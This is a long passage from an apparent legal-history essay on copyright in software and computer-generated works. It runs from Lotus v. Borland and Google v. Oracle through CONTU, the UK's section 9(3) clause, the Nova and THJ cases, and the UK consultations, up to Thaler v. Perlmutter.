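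In *Lotus Development Corp. v. Borland International Inc.*, the trial judge found infringement, but the appeals court in Boston reversed the decision (Stahl, 1995). Judge Stahl accepted that Lotus's developers had made some expressive choices in naming and arranging the menu commands. But people operated the program through the menu, as they operate a video recorder through its buttons, and the statute excludes methods of operation however expressive they are. This departed sharply from *Apple v. Franklin*, where the existence of other ways to write the program had been enough for copyright and the court had given compatibility no weight. The Supreme Court took the case and divided equally in 1996, which left Borland's victory in place but set no national precedent.

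The Supreme Court did not decide a software copyright case on the merits until *Google v. Oracle* in 2021. Oracle owned the copyright in Java SE, a platform that includes ready-made code for thousands of tasks. A programmer who types *java.lang.Math.max* with the numbers 4 and 6, for example, gets 6. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Google LLC v. Oracle Am., Inc.* (2021) distinguishes the implementing code, which compares the numbers, from the declaring code, which names the task and places it in the platform's system. Google wrote its own implementing code for the tasks it used on Android phones, but copied about 11,500 lines of declaring code so that Java programmers could use commands they already knew.

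An appeals court had held that copyright protected the declaring code Google copied from Oracle's software interface, and had overturned a jury's finding of fair use. Ochoa (2021), in *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Fair Use in Google-Oracle Software Battle*, explains that the justices declined to decide whether copyright covers such an interface. They assumed "for argument's sake" that it does, and ruled 6 to 2 for Google because its use was fair. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that the declaring code was bound up with uncopyrightable ideas, such as the way the tasks were organised, which put it further than most programs from "the core of copyright". In dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas replied that Congress had protected instructions used "directly or indirectly" in a computer and had made no exception for declaring code.

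### Easy entry, narrow rights

Copyright in the text of a program remains strong. Altai paid for the lines Arney copied, and Franklin lost because it had duplicated Apple's code. Judges have cut back protection for everything else in a program, including its structure, menus and interfaces. Protection for the text still requires a human author, which matters now that AI systems write much new code.

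Photographs followed a similar course. They qualified for copyright easily, but the vodka-bottle pictures received only thin protection. When almost anything qualifies, courts have to protect competition in deciding what counts as infringement. This weakened protection for software more than for photographs, because a program has to be efficient and work with other programs, and judges came to treat both needs as reasons to permit copying.

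Leaving judges to draw the line was slow and expensive. The trial court alone issued four opinions in the Lotus litigation, and Oracle's lawsuit against Google lasted more than ten years. Congress never set up the second commission that Walker suggested.

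## Who is the author of computer output: American and British answers, 1965 to 1988

A program is a text somebody wrote, but running it can produce something else that looks like a work, such as a tune, a drawing or a table of figures. By the time American judges accepted programs as literary works in the early 1980s, officials in Washington had been puzzling over program output for about 25 years.

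### "Push Button Bertha"

In 1956 two mathematicians, Martin Klein and Douglas Bolitho, programmed a Datatron computer to write popular songs. The program picked a note using a table of random numbers and tested it against six rules, three derived from a year of hit songs and three from Mozart's rules for writing melodies. It stored each note that passed all six and continued until it had a complete tune (Bridy 2016, *The Evolution of Authorship*). It could write 4,000 songs an hour.

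The U.S. Copyright Office refused to register the machine-composed song "Push Button Bertha", explaining only that nobody had ever tried to register a machine's music. Bridy points out that the copyright statute gave the Office no ground for refusing, and infers that officials already assumed authors are human.

Even on that assumption, Klein and Bolitho could have argued that they provided the structure of the melodies through their six rules. Composers such as John Cage used rules and chance to settle what an audience would hear. In *AI authorship has been here before*, a summary of a 2026 article by the law professor Zvi Rosen, Buteau points out that such composers still provided the structure. But rules for writing melodies are a method, which copyright does not cover, and Klein and Bolitho's notes came from a random-number table.

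By 1965 applicants had claimed copyright in an abstract drawing and several compilations, all made by computers. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Annual Report of the Examining Division, Copyright Office* (1965), officials wrote that they could not refuse a work just because someone had used a computer to make it. A manuscript does not lose copyright because the writer used a typewriter. They thought the crucial question was whether a human was the author and the computer only the instrument, or whether the work was "conceived and executed not by man but by a machine".

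Abraham Kaminstein, the Register of Copyrights, repeated the question in the Copyright Office's annual report that year. He counted selection and arrangement as authorship, along with literary, artistic and musical expression. Someone who used a computer to print a directory could therefore be its author by choosing and ordering the entries.

The 1965 question is easy when either the person or the machine did everything. It is harder when a person conceives a work in outline and a machine fills in the rest, as when someone prompts an AI today. A photographer also leaves the execution to a machine, and the Copyright Office had registered photographs for decades.

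The examiners also expected to make mistakes, because an application might not describe how a work was made, and they would then register works they would otherwise have refused. They had little time to investigate, since registrations had grown by about 30 percent in ten years and budgeted positions by about 8 percent. By 1973 the agency's handbook for examiners stated that a work must "owe its origin" in some sense to a human agent. Only the people who programmed the Datatron had thought its songs met this condition.

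### CONTU's inert instrument

Congress also asked CONTU, the commission whose advice on programs it adopted in 1980, to study works created with computers. CONTU's *Final Report* covers the subject in fewer than three pages. The commissioners found "no reasonable basis for considering that a computer in any way contributes authorship". They called the computer an inert instrument, like a camera or a typewriter, which does only what a person directs it to do. They thought the possibility that machines might one day create works independently was too speculative to consider, citing a letter from John McCarthy, the director of Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory.

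According to the commissioners, every such work results from the data, the instructions in the program and the "direct discretionary intervention of a human". This describes an animator who has a computer fill in frames, or an economist who runs raw figures through a program to produce a forecast, but it does not describe the Datatron well. The commissioners mentioned programs that select notes and arrange them into a composition, but did not say what the human contributed in that case.

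The commissioners thought the author was obviously "one who employs the computer". If several employees of one company worked on a statistical table, the employer was the author, and if independent people worked together, they were joint authors. The commissioners treated authorship of the program as a separate question and compared the program to a novel that someone else translates. The translator needs the novelist's permission, but the novelist does not become the author of the translation. Similarly, the owner of a program could object to its unlawful use but could not claim authorship of its output.

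The commissioners also wrote that copyright depends on "at least minimal human creative effort at the time the work is produced". A programmer's creative effort comes earlier, and a user who presses a button and receives a finished song contributes almost nothing when it appears. Read literally, this condition would therefore leave the song without an author, even though the commissioners suggested that the user was the author.

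CONTU's own evidence pointed to the same gap. It said that its approach matched the Copyright Office's practice, but examiners there asked applicants how they had composed music with a computer and registered it only if the applicant had controlled its production enough, a test that some applicants could fail. CONTU nevertheless recommended no new legislation, and asked Congress and the Copyright Office to keep watching the technology.

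### Minstrel

In *Intellectual Property Rights in an Age of Electronics and Information* (1986), the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, called it "misleading" to think of programs as inert in the way that cameras and typewriters are. Some programs could already summarise articles, a task that might count as original authorship if a person did it. Another program, SYNGEN, suggested chemical reactions, some of them completely new.

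The agency illustrated the problem with an invented lawsuit. A programmer writes Minstrel, a program that picks notes at random, combines them into melodies and chords with an algorithm, and stores the results. The programmer lets a composer use it "to see what it could do", and the composer chooses a piece and improves it. Minstrel incorporates the changes into its algorithm and produces more pieces, gradually adapting to the composer's taste. The composer then leaves with the finished *Etudes for Unaccompanied Computer* and licenses them to a record company and a publisher. The programmer, who never signed a contract with the composer, sues.

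The agency asked who authored the *Etudes* and the altered program, and whether the *Etudes* were an adaptation of Minstrel, but it did not answer. CONTU's approach works fairly well for the *Etudes*, because the composer chose and revised them, and it leaves the programmer with copyright in the original program. It works less well for the altered program, to which the composer contributed without writing any code. A composer who had simply taken the first piece Minstrel produced would have made no creative choice on which to base a claim.

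American judges had given little guidance on who authored computer output. In a 1982 case about a copied video game, the defendant argued that players were co-authors of what appeared on the screen. The court disagreed because much of the display repeated itself and players could not control it. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that answer to become less useful as programs gave people more choice. It warned that courts would in effect be making policy if Congress did not act.

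In *Allocating Ownership Rights in Computer-Generated Works*, the law professor Pamela Samuelson (1986) compared the programmer, the user and the machine as possible owners and chose the user. She rejected the machine because it needs no incentive to produce anything, so giving it rights would serve no purpose. She returned to the user and the programmer in a 2020 column in Communications of the ACM, arguing that the user possesses the output, discovers that it may be worth something, often edits it, and is usually in the best position to sell it. The program's owner, she added, has already charged the user for the program.

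Samuelson and CONTU both chose the user, but for different reasons. CONTU assumed that the user had created something, whereas most of Samuelson's reasons hold even if the user did very little. Those reasons are better arguments for a legislature than for a judge, who has to determine where the expression came from. They also apply only if somebody needs to own the output, as Samuelson acknowledged in the column by writing "if anyone".

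In the column, she called the issue in the mid-1980s a "toy problem" because programs had not yet generated anything of commercial importance. That is fair for artificial intelligence but too broad for computer output in general. The Office of Technology Assessment had heard of disputes over code translated by compilers and circuit layouts produced by programs. In London, a national newspaper had just gone to court over output produced by a computer.

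### The prize grids

A British committee under Mr Justice Whitford reviewed copyright law in 1977 and also regarded the computer as a tool. CONTU cited the committee in support, while calling its conclusions "rather summary". Whitford's committee thought the author was whoever devised the instructions and originated the data that produced the result, but CONTU thought that neither writing the program nor supplying the data made someone the author of the output.

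Whitford applied his view in *Express Newspapers v Liverpool Daily Post* (1985). The *Daily Express* ran a competition in which readers compared the letters on a card with grids printed in the newspaper. Other papers reprinted the grids so that readers could check their cards without buying the *Express*. The defendants argued that the grids had no author because a computer had produced them.

A&O Shearman's *Ownership of AI-generated content in the UK* (2024) reports Judge Whitford's reasoning that the programmer had used skill and labour to prepare the letter sequences, and that the computer was only the tool that carried out his instructions. Whitford thought treating the computer as the author was as unrealistic as treating a pen as the author "rather than the person who drives the pen". The grids qualified as literary works.

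The comparison to a pen understates what the computer did, because the programmer set the conditions and left the machine to find letters that met them. Klein and Bolitho had made their songs in much the same way. American officials had not found an author in such a process, but a British judge did.

British judges tended to find a human author. In 1927, for example, a judge ruled on a text that a medium named Cummins had written in a trance and attributed to a spirit. Bond, who had copied parts of it, argued that it had no human author. The judge held that Cummins was the author because she had put the spirit's message into English.

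### From no clause to a clause

The British government at first saw little need to legislate. Its 1981 consultation paper on copyright reform said that works created with a computer's help should still require sufficient skill and labour, but didn't explain how this would work. A 1986 policy paper proposed deciding authorship as for any other work, by asking "who, if anyone, has provided the essential skill and labour". The words "if anyone" meant that some output might have no author and no copyright.

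That possibility worried the computing industry. *Time to repeal section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act* (2025) uses archives to trace the lobbying that followed. The lobbyists feared that the 1956 copyright statute did not adequately protect computer output unless a human author directly controlled both its conception and its execution. Weather charts that a program drew overnight from instrument readings, with nobody present, might have failed that test. The lobbyists asked for a related right like the one for sound recordings and films. According to Ong, in *The UK's Curious Case of Copyright for AI-Generated Works*, the worry was that investors would hold back if competitors could freely copy the output.

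The 2025 article concludes that the fears were unfounded, because courts have since been willing to find human authors behind highly automated output, and that Parliament could now repeal the clause without causing much uncertainty. The fears were harder to dismiss in 1987, when one trial judge had ruled in the industry's favour but a government paper had suggested that some output had no author.

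The government put a clause in its copyright bill, which reached the House of Lords in November 1987. Lord Young, the trade secretary, presented the clause as the first attempt in any country's copyright legislation to deal specifically with artificial intelligence. He said it would allow investment in such systems "to be made with confidence".

The government did not give the lobbyists the separate right they had asked for. Its bill distinguished literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works, which had to be "original", from sound recordings, films and broadcasts, which did not. It put computer output in the group that had to be original. The Lords debated that word on 30 November 1987, according to Hansard (1987), the official record of Parliament. Lord Williams of Elvel, for the Opposition, moved to delete it to find out what it meant. Lord Denning, a retired judge, thought the meaning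 simple: the author "has written it himself and not copied it from someone else".

Lord Beaverbrook, speaking for the government, agreed that an original work need not be novel, but said that creating it must involve a sufficient degree of skill, knowledge, creative labour, taste or judgement. Lord Kilbracken asked why the bill did not apply the word "original" to recordings and films too. Beaverbrook replied that this was perhaps partly tradition, and that other clauses already denied copyright to mere copies of them. If the government had accepted the lobbyists' proposal, nobody would have needed to ask whether a machine's output showed skill or taste.

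### Sections 9(3) and 178

Parliament passed the bill as the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. Section 178 defines a computer-generated work as one generated by a computer "in circumstances such that there is no human author". Under section 9(3), the author of such a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work "shall be taken to be the person by whom the arrangements necessary for the ...".

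Under this definition, if a judge finds that a person made the expressive choices, the work is an ordinary one and the clause does not apply. The *Express* grids would have fallen outside the clause, since Whitford had found a human author. Claimants have a reason to look for a human author, because ordinary copyright lasts longer.

The phrase "shall be taken to be" creates a deemed author, so Parliament could treat the person who made the arrangements as the author without claiming that they had written or drawn anything.

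Copyright in a computer-generated work lasts fifty years from the end of the calendar year in which the work was made. A computer-generated chart made in March 1990 stays in copyright until the end of 2040. The term for a human author was then life plus fifty years and is now life plus seventy. A fixed term suits a deemed author, which may be a company with no lifetime to measure.

The deemed author has no moral rights, such as the right to be named as the author or to object to distorting treatment of the work. Parliament gave these personal rights to human authors in the same Act, but it had little reason to give them to someone who had only arranged for a machine to produce a table. The clause sets a fixed term, grants no moral rights and gives ownership to whoever made the arrangements, so it resembles the related right that the lobbyists had wanted, except that the work must be original.

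A&O Shearman compares several ways lawyers have proposed around that requirement. Some read the clause as an exception to the originality requirement. Others would ask only whether the computer copied an earlier work, or would look for skill and labour in the arrangements. A leading textbook, *Laddie, Prescott and Vitoria*, suggests treating the output as original if a human would have needed intellectual effort to make the same thing. A&O Shearman prefers this last reading because it excludes trivial output, such as a simple drawing of a triangle.

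Denning's idea of originality fits the second proposal, since a machine can produce something without copying. Beaverbrook's list of skill, taste and judgement fits the third or fourth better, because someone has to supply those qualities, at least in theory. Members of Parliament who voted for the bill could have had either view in mind.

### A phrase from film production

The word "arrangements" came from the rules on films. The 1956 Act gave the copyright in a film to its "maker", defined as the person who undertook the arrangements necessary for making it. The copyright therefore went to whoever had organised the director, camera operators, editors and other contributors. In 1988 Parliament kept the phrase for films, extended it to the producers of sound recordings, and used it for computer-generated works.

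The arrangements test works well for a film because a producer raises the money, signs the contracts and hires the crew. Computer output has more candidates, including the programmer, any separate owner of the machine, the person who supplied the data and the person who pressed the key. If the composer using Minstrel had taken a piece without changing it, the composer could claim to have arranged its creation by running the program, and the programmer by writing the program and providing the computer. The statute does not specify which kind of arrangement counts for more. The High Court first had to choose between a programmer and a user in 2006, in the video-game case *Nova*.

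### Where else the clause exists

In comments to the US patent office, Abbott calls the United Kingdom the first jurisdiction to protect computer-generated works explicitly. Several others followed, most of them countries whose copyright law descends from Britain's, so Mondaq's 2026 summary, *UK government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed*, is wrong that no other jurisdiction has such a provision.

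New Zealand adopted the British wording almost unchanged in section 5 of its Copyright Act 1994, and Hong Kong did so in section 11(3) of its Copyright Ordinance of 1997. Both also copied the fifty-year term. South Africa amended its 1978 statute in 1992 to define the "author" of a computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work or computer program as the person who undertook the necessary arrangements.

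Ireland used the same phrase in section 21 of its Copyright and Related Rights Act 2000 but changed other parts. Its definition covers works whose author "is not an individual", and protection lasts seventy years from the date someone first lawfully makes the work available to the public. An unpublished work therefore has no fixed expiry date.

Bridy groups India with the British model, but since 1994 the Indian statute has named "the person who causes the work to be created" as the author. It does not mention arrangements. Someone who runs a program has a stronger claim under this wording than under the British wording, because pressing the key causes the output, whatever the programmer did beforehand.

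Countries that base copyright more firmly on the author's personality, including France, Germany, Greece, Switzerland and Hungary, have rejected non-human authorship, according to Bridy. For the United States, Bridy suggested that Congress could extend the work-made-for-hire rule, which covers staff writing, to works that a computer prepares autonomously. This would avoid giving rights to a machine or pretending that the programmer composed the output. The comparison has a weakness, though, because a staff writer is a human being who makes expressive choices, and a company has no such person to support its claim when a computer works alone.

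## The British clause on computer-generated works in use, 1988 to 2026

Parliament adopted section 9(3) to reassure investors in artificial intelligence, but hardly anyone has since gone to court over it. As of 2021, only the *Nova* case of 2006 had interpreted the clause (Goold, *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works*). In 2023 a dispute over charts made by software reached the Court of Appeal. Both sides had relied on the clause, but the judges did not need to apply it.

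### The pool game

Pocket Money was a coin-operated pool game for pubs and arcades. The player turned a knob to aim an on-screen cue, pressed a button to shoot, and could win cash. David Jones, a director of the small British company Nova, designed it in 2001. Nova took more than £600,000 in orders in January 2002, when it showed the game at a London trade fair, and another £1.4 million over the next five months. Two other companies then released pool games, Jackpot Pool and Trick Shot, and Nova sued them.

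Much of Nova's case was that the rival games copied the pictures its own game displayed on screen, so it had to show that it owned copyright in them. It did not allege that anyone had copied its code. Jones had drawn the table, balls and cue in Photoshop. During a game, the program laid the balls over the table and chose the picture of the cue at the right angle from many stored ones. Nobody had drawn the individual frames, which the program played in quick succession, as in a cartoon film.

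In *Nova Productions Ltd v Mazooma Games Ltd & Ors* (2006), Mr Justice Kitchin held that the frames were artistic works created either by Jones or by the program Jones had written, without deciding which. To the extent that the program had created them, section 9(3) treated Jones as the author because he had made the necessary arrangements. He had devised the look of each element and the rules for generating the frames, and had written the program.

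The player also affected what appeared, since the cue followed the knob and the timing of the button press set the power of the shot. Kitchin held that this did not make the player an author, because the player contributed no artistic skill or labour and made none of the arrangements. "All he has done is to play the game," he wrote. But the player's influence did count against Nova's separate claim that the game was a dramatic work, which Kitchin rejected partly because the sequence of images changed each time somebody played.

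The ruling on authorship did not help Nova, the deemed author's company. Kitchin rejected all its infringement claims, as Lord Justice Jacob recorded on appeal, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2007. Patry (2007) thought the claim about the program should have ended once it was clear that nobody had copied the code. The main judicial guidance on section 9(3) is a conditional passage in this case.

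It is unclear how that guidance applies to generative AI. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the deemed author of a general-purpose system's output will usually be the person who typed the prompt. *Nova* seems to favour the developer, who wrote the program, but its facts were different. Jones had drawn every ball and cue in advance and the player could only move them around, whereas Google's engineers had not decided that Gemini would draw a cat in spectacles. A judge could follow *Nova* and still choose the user, on the ground that the user did much more than play a game, though the developer could reply that it had built everything that made the picture possible.

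### The charts

In 2009 Andrew Mitchell, a British software developer, wrote a program called OptionNET Explorer to help with his own options trading. It uses market data to display a table of prices beside a graph of the trader's risk. Daniel Sheridan, who teaches options trading from Chicago, went into business with Mitchell and promoted the program to his students. They fell out, and Mitchell's side ended the licence in January 2016. Two days later, Sheridan's charts from the program appeared in a YouTube presentation and an online class.

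Mitchell's company, THJ Systems, argued that the charts were Mitchell's intellectual creation and that he was their author under section 9(3). Strictly, these claims were incompatible, because the section applies only where there is no human author. Sheridan replied that the charts simply plotted other people's data. He argued that any creativity came from the user, who chose the option and the time period and had therefore made the necessary arrangements. Both sides took "arrangements" to mean creative choices.

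In *THJ v Sheridan*, the trial judge accepted that a screenshot combines the work of the user and the program, but thought that Mitchell's algorithms were mainly responsible for the image. By the 2023 appeal, Sheridan no longer disputed that Mitchell was the author if the charts were original, so Lord Justice Arnold had to decide only whether they were original.

Arnold held that the trial judge had used the wrong test by asking whether Mitchell used enough skill and labour, as British judges did before *Infopaq* and as Kitchin had done in *Nova*. The judge should have asked whether the charts were their author's own intellectual creation, which Arnold called a more demanding test. The charts still passed. Mitchell had taken components from a software library, but he had decided where to put them, ordered the commands, picked the fonts and colours, and fitted a lot of information onto one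 screen. Arnold considered the creativity low, so only a close copy would infringe.

Nobody drew the individual graphs, whose shapes depended on the market. Arnold found them original because he looked at the layout, which Mitchell had settled in advance. Whitford had treated the *Express* prize grids in much the same way. A claimant who succeeds this way does not need section 9(3). Developers of image generators would find the approach harder to use, because they do not settle the layout of each picture.

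Arnold recommended mediation each time he gave permission to appeal in the dispute, because the costs seemed likely to far exceed what was at stake.

### Original, but without an author

The European test makes it difficult to see how section 9(3) can apply to anything. The section applies only to kinds of work that must be original, and a computer-generated work has no human author to make the creative choices that originality requires.

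Goold's article opens with the 2018 sale of *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy* at Christie's for $432,500, against an estimate of $7,000 to $10,000. Obvious Art, a French collective, had given 30,000 portraits to a machine-learning algorithm, which produced the picture. The programmer Robbie Barrat, then 19, had written the algorithm. Goold thinks lawyers should ask whether the clause has any effect before asking, as they usually do, whether someone like Barrat or the collective made the arrangements necessary to create the work.

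Goold argues that the clause is either redundant or takes works from the public that ought to be free. If the members of Obvious Art made enough creative choices to meet the originality test, they would be ordinary authors with full copyright, and the clause would be unnecessary. If nobody made such choices, the result depends on whether the clause requires originality. If it does, the portrait has no copyright, just as it would have none without the clause. If the clause is an exception to originality, the portrait has fifty years of protection, but Goold sees no good reason to protect it.

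The second reading would make the clause something like a related right. Goold finds little support for that in the Act. Parliament applied the clause to the traditional categories of work, placed it among the rules on who owns copyright, and did not add a new category of protected work.

Goold also rejects attempts to save the clause by giving "original" a special meaning, such as "new" or "not copied". He compares this to Humpty Dumpty making words mean whatever he chose. The Act already denies copyright to a sound recording or film copied from an earlier one, without calling this a requirement of originality.

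That objection is weaker than it sounds. A judge used the "not copied" meaning in 1916, and Lord Denning used it when the Lords debated this bill. Goold also relies on the government's 1986 policy paper, but that paper recommended against a special clause, and Parliament enacted one.

A stronger objection to the "not copied" reading comes from *THJ*, decided two years after Goold wrote. Arnold held that judges must, so far as possible, interpret the Act's originality requirement in line with the European cases, which leaves little room for a second meaning that applies only to computer-generated works.

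The UK government acknowledges the contradiction but doubts that a court would rule that the clause can never apply, since Parliament clearly meant it to have an effect. A judge would probably look for some way to make it work, but nobody can predict which way, so a business that relies on the clause cannot be sure that it owns the copyright it claims.

### The argument from investment

Defenders of the clause can reply that it was meant to protect investment, as Lord Young told Parliament, so protection should not depend on creativity. British copyright already works this way for what lawyers call entrepreneurial works: sound recordings, films, broadcasts and the typographical arrangement of published pages. A recording of birdsong gets the same protection as a recording of a song. The lobbyists behind the clause had asked for something similar.

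Goold accepts that investment can justify a right that does not require originality. The European database right, for example, protects a database only if someone invested substantially in it. But he wants evidence that people would produce too few computer-generated works without protection, and he has found none. AI has made such works cheaper to produce, so their makers need copyright less to recover their costs. Section 9(3) also has no investment threshold, so it would treat a person who typed one sentence the same as a company that spent years building a weather model.

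The government came to a similar view in 2026. It said computer-generated works may have been difficult and costly to make in the 1980s, but people can now make them in large quantities. It also thought the database right probably covers compilations of weather data today.

The database right protects collected readings, but it less clearly protects a computer's forecasts. In 2004 the European Court of Justice held, in a case about horse-racing fixtures, that the right rewards investment in finding existing data, not in creating new data. A company that runs an expensive model and sells the results therefore has the best remaining case for something like section 9(3), though it can restrict its customers by contract, and a copied forecast soon loses its value.

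The government also noted that the United States and China, which have no special clause, attract more AI investment than Britain. This suggests that investors can manage without one, but it doesn't show whether the clause has helped in Britain, because the three countries also differ in market size, capital supply and much else.

The two sides make opposite predictions about how protection would affect human authors. A reviewer of Goold's article objected that unprotected machine-made works would be cheap and would undercut human ones. Goold answered that the public gains if computers can meet demand without copyright, and that copyright gives authors control over their works but does not guarantee them an income. Many respondents to the government's recent consultation feared that protection would encourage people to flood the market with AI material. Either effect depends on whether people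 who generate works care about owning the copyright, and there is little sign that they do.

### From no change to a plan for removal

The government consulted on the clause from October 2021 to January 2022. The options were to keep the protection, remove it, or replace it with a narrower or shorter right. In June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the government decided to leave the law alone. It had no evidence that the clause was harmful, and thought AI was at too early a stage for a proper assessment.

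In 2022 the government kept the clause because nobody could show that it did harm. In the next consultation, from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025, the government said that it would prefer to remove the protection unless respondents gave sufficient evidence of its benefits.

The consultation drew 11,520 responses, many of them based on template letters, and much of the debate was about training AI on copyright works. Fewer than half of all respondents answered the questions on computer-generated works. Of the online respondents who did, 78 percent opposed keeping the protection. Only 34 percent answered a question about how removing it would affect their organisation. Of those, 41 percent, or about 14 percent of everyone who could have answered, expected a minor or significant negative effect.

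The 41 percent is surprising next to the 78 percent. In written comments on that question, respondents most often said that removal would cause confusion and that reform might be better. Some may also have feared losing copyright in works they make with AI assistance, although those works would keep it. The government suspected this misunderstanding in one response, which warned that licensing income would be lost if AI contributed 20 to 30 percent of the output of industries such as gaming. Neither percentage measures public opinion, since respondents chose to take part and most came from the creative industries.

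### Ideas for a different right

Respondents also proposed reforms, the most popular being to protect AI-assisted works but not wholly AI-generated ones, which removing the clause alone would achieve. Some wanted authors whose works had trained a model to share the rights in its output or the money from it. This would pay human creators, but someone would have to work out whose books or pictures had contributed to a given output and how much. Others would protect an output only if the user or developer disclosed which works were used to make it.

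A more practical suggestion was to turn the protection into an entrepreneurial right, like the one in a sound recording. The owner of an AI-generated picture could stop people from copying that picture, but not from generating a similar one. Because recordings need not be original to be protected, this would remove the contradiction Goold described.

Some respondents also wanted a shorter term, generally between two and ten years, to reflect how little effort an AI output takes. A computer-generated picture made in 2026 is currently protected until the end of 2076, if it qualifies. Under the proposed terms, counted the same way, protection would end between 2028 and 2036.

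If Goold is correct that the works should be free, a short right would do less harm than the present one, but its supporters would still need to show that anybody needs it. Like Germany's right in ordinary photographs, it could also lead to demands for payment over pictures that nobody meant to sell. Requiring substantial investment, as the database right does, would exclude most works made from casual prompts.

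### The 2026 report and what followed

On 18 March 2026 the government reported that it had found minimal evidence that anyone actively used the protection or that it had much economic effect. Few AI companies had commented in detail. OpenAI said that removal would not affect it because it does "not claim copyright over generated outputs". The government proposed to keep monitoring how people used the protection, but to remove it unless there was evidence that it still had value.

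The evidence that the clause goes unused is fair but incomplete. Copyright arises in Britain without registration, so there is no list of people who rely on section 9(3). A design agency might rely on the clause when selling AI-generated pictures to a client, and nobody outside the contract would know. OpenAI's answer also shows little about its customers, who would usually be the deemed authors on the government's reading. Still, few people said in the two consultations that they valued the protection.

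Removing section 9(3) would mostly affect text and still images. If someone used AI to generate a song without making any creative choices, the recording would still be protected as a sound recording. The melody and lyrics would lose whatever protection section 9(3) now gives them, so another singer could record the same song without permission. If a person had written the song, that singer would need a licence.

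The government has been slow to act on copyright and AI in general. In a letter of 13 October, *AI and copyright* (2026), Caroline Dinenage, chair of the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, complained that ministers had yet to set out what regulatory action they intended to take. She asked which minister was now responsible. Her six questions covered topics including digital replicas, labelling and licensing, but not computer-generated works.

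Design law, which protects the appearance of products, has a parallel rule for computer-generated work. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes a government plan to remove that protection too, in line with its plans for copyright. *Registered design disputes to get small claims court route for first time* (Young, 2026) reports that the government published its response to a consultation on designs on 4 November 2026 and promised legislation when parliamentary time allows. A designs bill would be a convenient place to repeal section 9(3) as well. The clause remains in force, and as of early December 2026 ministers do not appear to have made a final decision or introduced any bill to repeal it.

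## Whether AI outputs are protected: rulings and laws since 2022

Congress never enacted an equivalent of Britain's section 9(3), so copyright in the United States requires a human author. Two men have tested that requirement in court. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, sought copyright in a picture that he said no human had made. Jason Allen, a Colorado artist, said he had made his picture himself, using the AI system as a photographer uses a camera.

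### A picture with no human author

Thaler built a generative AI system called the Creativity Machine, which produced a picture he titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". In 2019 he applied to register the picture, naming the machine as its author and himself as its owner, and stating that the machine had created it autonomously. The Copyright Office refused, citing the Oscar Wilde case. Thaler agreed that the picture lacked traditional human authorship, but argued that requiring it was unconstitutional and that opinions "from the Gilded Age" could not settle the question for computers.

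Thaler also relied on the work-made-for-hire rule, under which a company counts as the author of what its staff write. The Copyright Office's Review Board replied that he had no contract with the machine. In court, he also argued that he was the author because he had instructed and directed the system. The district judge ruled against him in August 2023 and refused to consider this argument because Thaler had told the Office the opposite.

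The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal on 18 March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (Millett, 2025), basing its decision on the Copyright Act of 1976. The Act does not define "author", so Judge Millett worked out the meaning from the provisions that mention authors. An author can own property, sign a transfer and have a nationality, and joint authors intend to combine their work. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, and a widow, widower or children can exercise some of the rights after the author's death. None of these provisions fits a machine, and wherever Congress mentioned machines, it treated them as tools.

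Millett reasoned that the provisions taken together make sense only if authors are human, but she did not make any one of these attributes a condition of authorship. Married women in the nineteenth century, for example, wrote books that copyright covered, even though the law barred them from owning the copyrights. In her view, the work-made-for-hire rule also assumes a human creator, because Congress wrote that an employer is "considered the author", which means the law treats the employer as the author of something a human created first.

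Millett also relied on the question the Register raised in 1965, the agency's 1973 rule that a work must have a human origin, and CONTU's comparison of the computer to a typewriter. She inferred from these that Congress adopted a settled meaning of "author" when it passed the 1976 Act. CONTU did not report until 1978, so she also cited summaries of its earlier meetings, in which no member suggested that a computer could be an author. That silence is weak evidence of a settled meaning, but the 1973 rule is direct evidence. CONTU also said that the author is the person who employs the computer, which would have helped Thaler if he had claimed authorship on that basis from the start.

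Millett also quoted the piano-roll case, *White-Smith*, for the idea that when Congress leaves a statute alone, it may have accepted how judges read it. Justice Day drew that inference about rolls in 1908, and Congress changed the outcome the following year. Millett listed photographs, recordings and software as technologies that copyright came to cover because Congress directed it, not because judges gave settled words a new meaning. That description fits photographs and recordings well but software less well, because the Copyright Office had been registering programs for sixteen years before Congress defined them.

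Thaler argued that the human-authorship requirement would discourage creative work. Millett answered that machines do not respond to economic incentives, a point Samuelson had made in 1986. She acknowledged that people might one day build one that does respond to them, like the android Data in *Star Trek*, and left that problem to Congress and the Copyright Office.

The court decided only that a machine cannot be the author. It did not decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author, in which case Congress could not copy the British clause without an amendment. Nor did it decide whether Thaler could have been the author as the builder and user of the system, because he had given up that argument. Millett called disputes about how much AI a human author may use "neither here nor there". But she wrote that the author must be a human being, "the person who created, operated, or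 used artificial intelligence", a phrase that claimants who use AI can now quote.

Thaler asked the Supreme Court to hear the case in October 2025. Abbott's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* framed the question more broadly than the appeals court had, asking about works that an AI system outputs "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". On 23 January 2026, the Solicitor General filed a brief for the government opposing the petition, according to the law firm Reed Smith. On 2 March, the Court denied the petition without comment (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). People on both sides of the debate had asked the justices to clarify the law, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026).

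A refusal to hear a case does not endorse the decision below, and the ruling binds only the federal trial court in Washington. However, other appeals courts have reached similar conclusions. The Seventh Circuit denied copyright in a wildflower garden because its form came from nature. The Ninth Circuit rejected a suit brought in a monkey's name over photographs it had taken. The Ninth Circuit also required some human creativity in a case about a text that believers attributed to celestial beings, much as the English judge had done in 1927 when he named the medium Cummins as the author of a message supposedly from a spirit.

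### Prompts, edits and arrangement

Most people who use AI to make pictures want to know how much they must do to be the author. The U.S. Copyright Office addressed this question in its January 2025 report, after receiving more than 10,000 comments, about half of them on protection for outputs. The vast majority of those commenters agreed that copyright should not cover material generated wholly by AI. They disagreed about outputs to which a person had contributed something.

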